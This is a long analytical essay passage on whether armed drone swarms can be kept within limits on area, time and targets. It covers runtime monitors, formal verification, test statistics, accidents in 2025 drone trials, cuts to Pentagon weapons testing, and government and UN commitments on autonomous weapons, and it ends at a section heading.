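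A drone flying at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, plus another 10 metres if it takes half a second to react. At 60 metres from the fence, h is 60 − 50 = 10, and the drone can still stop in time. At 30 metres, h is 30 − 50 = −20, and the drone is still inside the fence but cannot stop before crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same point with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even though it has not yet hit the wall.

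A Simplex system can use h to decide when to switch to its baseline controller. If the decision module checks h ten times a second, a drone flying at a constant 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks. The baseline controller therefore has to take over while h is still at least 2 metres, or earlier if the drone might accelerate.

Other systems use the barrier function to adjust the drone's movement gradually. They restrict how fast h can fall:

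$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

The designer chooses α, which sets how cautious the system is. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and, for simplicity, the drone reacts without delay. When h is 20 metres, the filter lets h fall by at most 10 metres per second. At constant speed h would fall by 20 metres per second, so the filter applies half the available braking, 2.5 m/s². The filter brakes harder as h approaches zero, and at zero it brakes fully and h falls no further.

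These figures apply to a quadcopter, which can stop in mid-air. A winged drone has to turn instead. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its tightest turn at 20 m/s has a radius of 80 metres, so it needs twice as much room as the quadcopter, not counting any delay.

The guarantee holds only if the drone has the right value for d. Suppose a navigation error of 100 metres makes the drone calculate that it is 50 metres inside the fence when it is really 50 metres outside. The checked software then brakes as designed, but the drone comes to rest 100 metres beyond the fence. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are about mathematical models and become invalid when a real system differs significantly from its model.

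If engineers know how large the error can get, they can add it to the margin. For an error of up to 100 metres, the drone would have to start stopping 150 metres from the fence instead of 50. This leaves less room for fast flight, especially in a small area:

| Side of a square area | Share left with a 50 m margin | Share left with a 150 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 64% | 16% |
| 1 km | 81% | 49% |
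| 2 km | 90% | 72% |

Near a front line, where armies jam and fake satellite signals, engineers may not know the largest possible error in a drone's estimated position. A hundred geofences that rely on the same false signal could also all fail on the same mission, so proving that each drone's monitor works does little to establish how many drones would cross the boundary together.

### From one drone to a group

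Unlike a geofence, which applies to each drone separately, a minimum-distance rule applies to pairs of drones. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues gave every member of a group its own copy of Simplex and proved that the whole group then stays within its limits (*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2020).

Whether two drones collide depends on what both of them do, and a decentralised swarm has no planner to coordinate them. Mehmood and colleagues therefore split each shared limit in half, so that each drone can keep to its own half without negotiating by radio. This rules out some movements that would have been safe.

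Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 20 m/s and must stay at least 30 metres apart. Each needs 50 metres to stop, including the delay, so both must react by the time they are 130 metres apart. If only one drone has the software, it needs 4.5 seconds to stop, and the other would fly 90 metres in that time. Together they would cover 140 metres, which is more than the 130 metres between them, so they collide before the first drone has stopped.

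The proof therefore requires every drone to run the system. It also assumes that the drones are identical, that they start in a safe state, and that each can accurately sense its neighbours. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the method on flocking robots, ground rovers and a small electricity grid. These assumptions are reasonable there, but combat tends to undermine them. A drone with a damaged rotor no longer brakes like the others, and smoke can hide a neighbour, as in the imagined V2U attack.

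### What formal verification has proved

Runtime assurance monitors a swarm during flight, whereas formal verification tries to prove before launch that a model of the swarm has some property. In one common method, model checking, a program checks every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

Clare Dixon, Alan Winfield and Michael Fisher used model checking on Alpha, a simple algorithm that tries to keep robots in wireless contact. Each robot normally moves forward. If it loses contact with another robot and has too few connections left, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction. The researchers found that the algorithm does not guarantee that all the robots will eventually be connected.

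*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) reproduces this result and gives a counterexample with three robots on a 5 × 5 grid. All three end up moving south for ever, and one never rejoins the others. The model checker found this outcome even though it is not written into Alpha's rules. This is good evidence against the Lowy Institute's claim that the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be verified at all.

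The swarms in these proofs were tiny, however. The original models of Alpha could not go beyond three robots on an 8 × 8 grid. In one version, each robot could be in any of 64 cells, face any of four directions and be in either of two states of motion, giving 512 combinations. Counting whose turn it is to move, three robots have about 403 million joint states, and four would have about 275 billion.

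Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing each robot's position relative to one of the others, so that the same formation in a different corner of the grid no longer counted as a new state. This let them check three robots on a 16 × 16 grid. On a 6 × 6 grid, the time for one check fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes. Their computer had only 4 GB of memory, so a modern machine could go further, but each extra robot would still multiply the number of states enormously. Some of the results changed when they rewrote the model with explicit collision avoidance, so a proof about one model of an algorithm may not hold for another model of the same algorithm.

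Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed a method that, according to Antuña and colleagues, can identify a "cut-off", a swarm size that represents the behaviour of swarms of any size. If a property holds up to the cut-off, engineers do not need to check larger swarms. This is a strong reply to the objection that a large swarm has too many joint states to check, but the method does not handle large areas as well as the one by Antuña and colleagues.

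These shortcuts are easiest to justify when every robot follows the same rules, because an extra robot then adds no new kind of interaction. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that two of the approaches it reviews cover only such swarms. A group with one scout and two bombers would need a more complicated proof. The paper also warns that it is unclear how best to link proofs about individual robots to proofs about the team.

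Grid models also differ greatly from real flight. Drones move continuously, and several can move at once, whereas the robots in these checks of Alpha moved between cells one at a time. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) argues that complex properties require a model with both continuous motion and sudden changes of behaviour. It also reports that when researchers used models close to the robots' actual software and calculated how likely each outcome was, they could only check fewer than four robots.

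More recent work combines methods instead of relying on one proof. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compares a formal model of the whole swarm with simpler and more detailed simulations and with real robots. The comparison should reveal some cases where the model is wrong. *AERoS* (2023), a framework for assuring emergent behaviour, suggests that a fault such as a bad wheel may be easier to test than to model. None of these studies included an enemy trying to make the swarm fail.

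A bound can also reduce the severity of a flaw found by verification. On open ground, the lost Alpha robot would keep moving south indefinitely. A geofence would stop it even if it could not contact the other robots.

### The Swedish drone test

In January 2026, the arms company BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated a low-cost attack drone in Sweden that chose its own target within limits set by people. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up supported by NATO's DIANA accelerator, supplied the targeting software. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

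A person started the drone's mission by pressing a button, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target it had detected, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communications, though a pilot was on standby to take over.

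People decided where the drone would operate and what it would look for, and software did the rest, which is roughly the arrangement that defenders of bounds have in mind. But keeping a drone within bounds is unusually easy in a demonstration, because the organisers can control who and what is on the ground. The test also used only one drone, so it provides no evidence about whether bounds hold for a group.

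The map's value as a safeguard depends on what enforced it. A map used only for navigation does not limit a drone, but it becomes a bound if a monitor turns the drone back at the edge. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes another demonstration, in February or earlier, and lists five software modules for searching, estimating positions, ranking targets, navigating and steering. It does not mention an independent monitor that could override them. The drone may have had one anyway, but a buyer would have good reason to ask whether it did.

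Scaleout presents swarming as the next step, with drones that divide up search areas and hand targets to one another. The area limit would be easy to apply to a swarm because each drone could carry the same map. A limit on the total number of attacks would be harder to apply because the drones would need a shared record of which targets they had already attacked.

### Wrong targets inside the area

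Premise 4 is too pessimistic about limits on area, time and the number of attacks, provided that the drones know where they are and the limits don't depend on radio contact. It is much more convincing about limits on target type, because a drone can stay inside its permitted area for the whole mission and still hit a school bus.

A barrier function cannot prevent an attack on an unlawful target, because no sensor measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target the way a navigation system measures distance. Software can block an attack unless its confidence in the target exceeds a threshold, but the confidence score comes from the same network that may have misidentified the target, so a misidentification with a high score passes the check.

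Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog and low contrast in the Swedish winter made recognition harder for its software, and that camouflage and new kinds of target would make the software less accurate over time. Andreas Hellander, its chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city.

His solution is to retrain the software on data from the field, perhaps several times in one day or operation. Frequent updates could well reduce mistakes but, like the V2U's, they can leave earlier tests out of date. Scaleout describes sending new models to entire swarms without manual intervention, so one bad update could give every drone the same fault. One advantage of a geofence monitor is that it can stay the same while the rest of the software changes.

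### Civilians who enter the area

An area limit determines where the drones can strike but not who will be there. A commander who knows about a school can exclude it from the strike area, but the exclusion no longer covers a family that leaves the school and walks down the road.

A short time limit helps, but even a brief gap can matter. When Scaleout's system loses sight of a target, it flies to the target's last known position and searches for it again. Thirty seconds is long enough for a family on foot to move 45 metres, or for a civilian lorry to park where a military one stood. The drone would have to detect the change by itself, which would again depend on recognition.

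Designers could instead require the drone to break off whenever it detects a person nearby. This rule would err on the side of caution, since mistaking a tree for a person would only waste a sortie. But it would make the drone useless against soldiers, and it would not protect people the camera failed to see, such as those inside a building or under a market stall roof.

### Group effects that individual limits miss

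A swarm can also go wrong while every drone keeps within its own limits, such as staying inside a boundary and not hitting its neighbours. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes an example in which one robot's wheels stopped turning but everything else on it still worked. The other robots stayed near it, which kept the whole swarm in place. In an armed swarm, the same effect could leave twelve drones circling over a village until their batteries ran out.

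Attacks can add up similarly. Suppose each of twelve drones may attack one vehicle in a convoy, and a commander has judged that a single explosion would not endanger the houses along the road. If all twelve pick the vehicle nearest the houses, each has obeyed its instructions, but the residents face twelve explosions instead of one. The distributed version of Simplex would not prevent this, because Mehmood and colleagues mainly consider limits on single drones and pairs.

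Researchers have started to work on limits for the swarm as a whole. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large swarm as a distribution, much as a weather map shows rain without plotting each drop, and applies barrier functions to that distribution. A designer could require, for instance, that no more than 5% of the swarm is ever over a certain district. The paper also identifies conditions under which members can compute how to comply using only information from others within communication range.

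So far they have shown this in simulation, and the distribution matches the individual drones exactly only as the swarm becomes very large. A 5% limit allows 50 drones over the district in a swarm of 1,000, but only 0.6 of a drone in a swarm of twelve, so a designer would have to choose between none and one. The swarms armies have reportedly used in combat are much closer to twelve drones than to 1,000.

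## Assurance and the evidence that limits hold

Proofs that a swarm will stay within its limits apply to mathematical models, and only tests can show whether real drones match those models. According to the second half of premise 4, tests cannot show this well enough to make up for poor foresight and late correction.

Assurance is the engineering term for the work of building confidence in a system. *AERoS* quotes an international standard that defines it as planned and systematic activities that provide "adequate confidence" that something will meet its requirements. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a paper on drone safety, describes the result as justified confidence. The need for justification distinguishes assurance from reassurance. A minister's statement that people will always be in control may make the public feel more confident, but it gives nobody a way to check whether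 it is true. A successful test flight gives better grounds for confidence because the test could have failed.

Assurance traditionally leads to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the twelve drones over a square of sea, the main claim might be that none will attack anything outside the square during a one-hour mission. Supporting claims might be that each drone knows its position to within 100 metres, that its monitor turns it back in time, and that no message from another drone can switch the monitor off. Engineers would back each claim with flight logs, a proof or an inspection of the code. A critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of the whole swarm. The case would not cover flying the same drones over a town, which is a different use.

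### Why checking each drone is not enough

International standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots, but *AERoS* notes that they do not cover the safety of a swarm as a whole. Most also assume that engineers work from requirements through design to construction and testing. This works well when engineers can divide the requirements for a system among its parts. That is hard to do for a swarm, because the group can do harm even when every drone stays within its own limits, as in the convoy example. Individual drones still need to be checked, since one with bad brakes is dangerous alone or in a swarm, but somebody also has to test the group.

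Civil aviation has the same problem. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes emergent behaviour in search-and-rescue swarms as a certification challenge. It proposes a safety monitor on separate hardware in each drone, partly because a swarm reorganises itself according to which drones are healthy, and a faulty drone may report that it is healthy. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested the design in flight.

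### The six stages of AERoS

The most detailed proposal for assuring a swarm as a group comes from researchers at the universities of Bristol and York. They adapted AERoS from York's guidance on machine learning and applied it to a swarm of robots that would collect, store and return coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The assurance work runs alongside development in six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the robots, their surroundings and what the group should achieve. It then lists hazards for the whole group, such as blocked paths.
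2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case. An expert reviews the limits, and the team tries them out in simulation.
3. **Data.** The team decides which surroundings and faults the tests must include, how to measure success, and how much information each robot may have.
4. **Behaviour.** Engineers write or evolve rules for individual robots and test whether the group does its job.
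5. **Verification.** The team checks the group's behaviour against the requirements from stage 2, using formal verification, simulation or physical tests, whichever suits the requirement.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the software on the real robots, records where it expects reality to differ from the tests, and tests again in realistic settings where it can shut down the whole swarm.

Each stage adds a piece to the safety case, and a problem found at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The researchers give example requirements with numbers:

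| Concern | Requirement for the coat robots |
|---|---|
| Collisions faster than 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one a day without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
| Congestion | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site |
| Speed near guests | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres |
| Speed near trained staff | Below 0.5 m/s within 2 metres |
| Close approaches | Fewer than 10 approaches to within 2 metres of a person in 1,000 seconds, counting all robots |
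| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

Some of these limits make sense only for a group. If 50 robots each come within 2 metres of someone once in 1,000 seconds, the swarm makes 50 close approaches in that time, which is five times the limit, even though no single robot has done anything unusual.

The evidence behind the table is still thin. The researchers validated nearly all the requirements in a simulated copy of a laboratory 4 metres square, a very different setting from an event with 10,000 guests. They also acknowledge that they have not yet completed the whole process for a single swarm.

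An armed swarm's main hazard is a wrong attack, so it would need different requirements that limit how often one happens and how many drones a single fault can affect. The cloakroom researchers also require the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that report their location to the robots, which is the one requirement they left out of their simulation. An army could give such devices to its own soldiers but not to civilians in an enemy-held town, so the drones would have to recognise people by camera.

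An enemy would also change how a swarm needs to be tested. The coat robots must cope when 10% of them lose communication, but a jammer could cut off every drone at once. The robots need to work only on dry, smooth floors with a slope of up to 20 degrees, whereas an enemy will look for conditions that the designers left out. AERoS calls for an equal number of simulations in each test environment, which is sensible for a cloakroom, but weapon testers would do better to spend most of their time on the worst environments and have a separate team search for worse ones.

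### How many clean sorties it takes

One of the example requirements in *AERoS* is that engineers repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times". Statistics can supply a minimum. Suppose a swarm has a fixed probability p of a serious failure, such as a wrong attack, on every sortie. The probability that it completes n independent sorties without one is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

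$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n sorties without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on a swarm's failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true failure rate could therefore still be about 3% after 100 clean sorties and 0.3% after 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a swarm fails on fewer than one sortie in 10,000, an army needs about 30,000 clean sorties, which would take twelve years at ten every working day. If the swarm failed once, the army would need about 47,000 sorties in total. One failure in 10,000 is not an especially strict target, since an army flying 50 sorties a day at that rate would expect a serious failure about every 200 days.

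Each trial has to be a sortie by the whole swarm. If a swarm of twelve drones has flown 2,500 clean sorties, that only shows that the failure rate is below about one in 830 sorties, even though the manufacturer could advertise 30,000 clean drone flights. Twelve drones with the same software in the same weather are not twelve independent trials, because a common-cause failure would affect all of them. Some failures also appear only when the drones fly together.

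The calculation also holds only if future sorties resemble the tests. Thirty thousand flights over a desert range in good weather would reveal little about how the system would perform over a town under jamming.

A software update can restart the count of failure-free tests, because the earlier tests were of the old version. If a manufacturer updates its software every week and flies 50 test sorties between updates, tests of the current version cannot bring the upper limit on its failure rate below about 6%. Engineers may be able to reuse some of the earlier evidence if they can show that the update did not change the relevant code. But *The DoD’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that a single update could cause a cascading failure, and that armed forces can field new software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

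Swarmer's software has reportedly supported 100,000 combat missions. If these were all swarm sorties flown without failure on one version of the software, they would put the failure rate below about one in 33,000. The published claim does not include the number of software versions or the number of missions that went wrong.

Some cloakroom requirements would take far longer to test than any of this. One allows hard collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally has one such collision a day, engineers would need about 8 million days of operation with the fault, and as many without it, to tell a 0.1% rise from chance, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root.

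Engineers usually know more about a swarm than how often it has failed. Suppose the drones can attack outside their area only if the planning software sends one across the boundary and the geofence monitor then fails to stop it. If the planner sends no drone across in 300 sorties, the chance that it will do so is below about 1% per sortie. Testers can then order the swarm across the boundary 300 times. If the monitor stops it every time, the monitor's chance of failing is also below about 1%. Multiplying the two puts the chance of an attack outside the area below about one in 10,000 per sortie. This takes 600 test sorties instead of 30,000, although the overall confidence is nearer 90% than 95%.

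This shortcut works only if the two failures are independent. A faked satellite signal could send the drones across the boundary and also hide the crossing from the monitor, so the tests would have to include faked signals. The shortcut also requires a separate safeguard to test. A geofence is one, and engineers need not restart its test count when they update the planner, but target recognition usually has no independent check. Premise 4 therefore understates what tests can show about area limits, but tests alone are unlikely to show that wrong attacks inside the area are very rare.

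### What simulation adds and what it misses

A computer that can simulate a sortie in one second can run 30,000 in just over eight hours. Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous or expensive to fly. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could simulate dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in the open air. Engineers could also simulate the loss of any combination of drones in a swarm without damaging real ones.

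Even 30,000 simulated sorties without a failure only put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. If its programmers assumed that radio links never drop, every run contains the same mistake, and further runs will not reveal it. Wind between buildings, smoke and worn parts are hard to model accurately. The enemy is harder still, because a simulated enemy can use only tactics that the programmers thought of or that their software can discover within the simulator's rules.

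Engineers can narrow the gap between simulated and real results by flying some of the simulated missions with real drones. Suppose one drone in 100 misses an abort order in the simulator, but one in 20 misses it on the range. The engineers can then correct the simulator's radio model and rerun the missions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, similarly concludes that autonomous robots need simulations, physical tests and real-world trials.

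This comparison is possible only for conditions that testers can create. DOT&E reports that American open-air ranges have gaps in their ability to test long-range attacks by networked, coordinated weapons, which is roughly what armies want large swarms to do. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that even before the Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff, the office lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new technologies such as AI.

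In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) write that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations, because subsystems interact unpredictably and missions bring unexpected situations. This is true, but a safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What went wrong in the trials of 2025

The public record of drone trials consists mostly of accidents that journalists uncovered. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

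A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes this accident to a person who sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product. The boats were unarmed, and nobody has reported that they were coordinating as a swarm. Even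 so, the July collision could not have happened in a test of either boat on empty water.

Another Navy test, in May 2025, came closer to a group failure. *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, The Daily Upside's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that more than a dozen drone boats stopped during the exercise. They were running Lattice, the American company Anduril's command-and-control program, and idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. If this was a deliberate fallback, it may have worked as designed in each boat. Stopping is often safest for a single faulty boat, but a dozen boats stopped together obstruct other vessels. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that reproduces parts of the article, adds that crews spent the night towing the boats to shore and that the Navy said it had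 handled the exercise safely.

Anduril's aircraft had accidents too. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that one of its Altius drones fell from 2.4 kilometres over an Air Force base in Florida and another spiralled into the ground. A Ghost X helicopter drone came down out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem, according to DroneXL (2025). An interceptor drone crashed that August and started a 22-acre fire.

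In a statement quoted by Sherwood News, the company replied, "We do fail… a lot," and presented the failures as part of its method of testing constantly and fixing what breaks. A spokesperson told Reuters that the accidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

The first reply has considerable merit. Engineers who push a prototype until it breaks learn more than those who repeat an easy demonstration, and a company that punished every crash would soon stop running hard tests. The second reply is weaker. Even 300 tests without an accident would leave a possible failure rate of 1%, and these tests included accidents. They also involved different machines, tasks and software versions, so nobody can combine them into one rate. Tests can find faults or demonstrate reliability, but if the manufacturer changes the design to fix a fault, the earlier flights are no longer direct evidence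 of the new version's reliability.

The disputed European trials involved Virtus, an attack drone from the German start-up Stark. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Virtus had missed on all four strike attempts in trials with British and German forces. At a British exercise in Kenya, Stark launched two drones, and both missed "considerably", one person told Resilience Media for its article *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*. One drone's battery caught fire. Two other German start-ups at the exercise completed their demonstrations, according to The Jerusalem Post. Stark replied that it relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*.

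DroneXL (2026) reports that by February 2026 Stark had improved its results and then signed framework agreements with the German armed forces. Neither the misses nor the recovery is strong statistical evidence. After four misses in four attempts, the true hit rate could still be as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for clean sorties, and after four hits in four attempts the miss rate could be just as high. These were also single drones, so even a long series of hits would not establish how a swarm would behave.

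### Who checks the evidence

The makers of a swarm and the officers who want it both have reasons to accept weak evidence, so it matters whether anyone else examines the tests. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine, while a new weapon is still under study or development, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Verbruggen thinks an early start is essential because defence projects rarely change course once people have committed money and reputations to them.

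The rule also covers new means and methods of warfare. This matters for swarms, because an army could buy twelve drones that have each passed a review and then link them with new software. Linking them may change what they can attack and how many might strike together, so there is a good case for a new review. The same case applies to an update that changes how the drones choose targets.

But each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the results, and decides how much test data is enough. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although its defence department conducts legal reviews under its own policy. A lawyer who reviews a swarm also depends on the engineers' test results. If they tested the swarm only in open fields, she cannot tell from those results whether it can distinguish civilians from soldiers in a town.

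In the United States, DOT&E is responsible for checking whether weapons tests are realistic. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. It reports directly to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the military services do not make the final judgment on whether the weapons they buy work.

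In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cut with an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of civilian staff fell to 30 and had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

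*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, finds that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes on weapons outside their expertise. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that staff pointed to gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Those gaps would be particularly serious for swarms, since jamming can defeat both an abort order and a geofence.

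The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. But the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, and its staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid realistic tests. GAO identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

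Hegseth made a serious argument for moving faster in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers may die if they have to wait years for a perfect drone when an adequate one could reach them sooner. The argument works best when the soldiers who run the extra risk also benefit from the speed. Civilians near a swarm's targets share the risk of an undetected fault but gain nothing from earlier delivery.

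In a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August 2026, members of Congress complained that the department had not supplied any analysis to justify the cuts. They also objected that on 30 July the testing office had withdrawn 25 years of unclassified annual test reports from its public website. Readers now need a military access card to see the reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The Pentagon said it restricted access because adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses.

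That danger is real, since an enemy who knew which conditions made a swarm fail could try to create them. But the office had written these reports for the public, and the law requires an unclassified version that needs no special controls. Testers could also withhold the conditions and still publish how many sorties a swarm had flown, how many had failed, and whether the software had changed since.

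## Official commitments and international rules

Governments have promised, in varying terms, to keep autonomous weapons under human control. A few of these promises would rule out particular swarms, but most let the army that owns a swarm judge whether it has complied.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which first appeared in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any type of weapon.

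That phrase does not mention control or require anyone to approve each strike. In 2018 the US delegation said at UN talks that "appropriate" was a flexible word because no single level of judgement suits every situation. It said people could exercise judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who sends twelve drones to attack warships in a square of open sea could therefore comply, even if nobody looks at a target before the drones hit it. The directive does not define which level is appropriate, so a critic would struggle to prove that any launch had broken this rule.

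The testing duties are more concrete. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. Designers must reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. If the system changes, such as through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. These requirements are close to the bounds described earlier, and an inspector could check them. However, they depend on realistic tests, and the Pentagon office that oversees such tests has lost much of its staff.

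Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before it reaches the troops. The directive exempts three main groups from this review:

- weapons that attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected
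- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming equipment such as missiles, under an operator's supervision
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent, though not the requirement for a legal review.

The first exemption matters most for swarms. A swarm needs no senior review if an operator picks four radar vehicles and twelve drones divide them up, but it does need one if she tells the same drones to find and attack any radar in the area. Under the directive, the need for review depends mainly on who chose the targets, and much less on how the drones coordinate. A swarm whose group behaviour is poorly understood could therefore avoid the review, although the testing duties would still apply.

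The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons binds officials inside the department, but it gives harmed civilians no rights they can enforce in court. A defense secretary can also rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days, but that requirement doesn't let lawmakers block the change.

### What other governments promise

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control". If Britain dropped the rule that people choose targets, as press reports in 2026 suggested it might, ministers could still claim to be keeping the 2022 commitment, because people would be involved in designing the drones and setting the search area.

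NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, the most relevant to swarms, includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This would be hard with a swarm that has lost its radio link. The principles are not legally binding, and each ally applies them itself.

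China told the UN talks in 2022 that it wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A swarm with a working abort order would probably fall outside this definition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among the 40 countries that had called for new law, with the note "on use only". A law limited to use would leave China free to develop the weapons.

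Russia calls human control an important element of compliance with humanitarian law, but insists that each state should decide what form that control takes. Its delegation told a September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript.

Ukraine took a stricter line on wording, although it has more reason than most countries to want autonomous drones quickly. Its delegation argued that any responsible commander must want a weapon to be predictable and reliable, so a text that required both would reflect "ordinary common sense". The statement is in the United Nations' transcript of the expert talks in Geneva, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine evidently did not think this requirement would severely weaken its army, though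 the statement does not prove that Ukrainian units meet it.

### The rolling text of December 2025

The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision that the other 127 want. At its review conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules but could not get consensus. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible.

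In 2023 the parties agreed by consensus to ask the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a draft he kept revising, known as the rolling text.

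The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December of that year, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and lists ways to achieve them:

- People should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself.
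- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself.

The prohibition would be firm, but states only "should" take the listed measures. Diplomats argued about such wording for years because "should" only recommends a measure, while "must" makes it a duty.

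### The dispute over "predictable"

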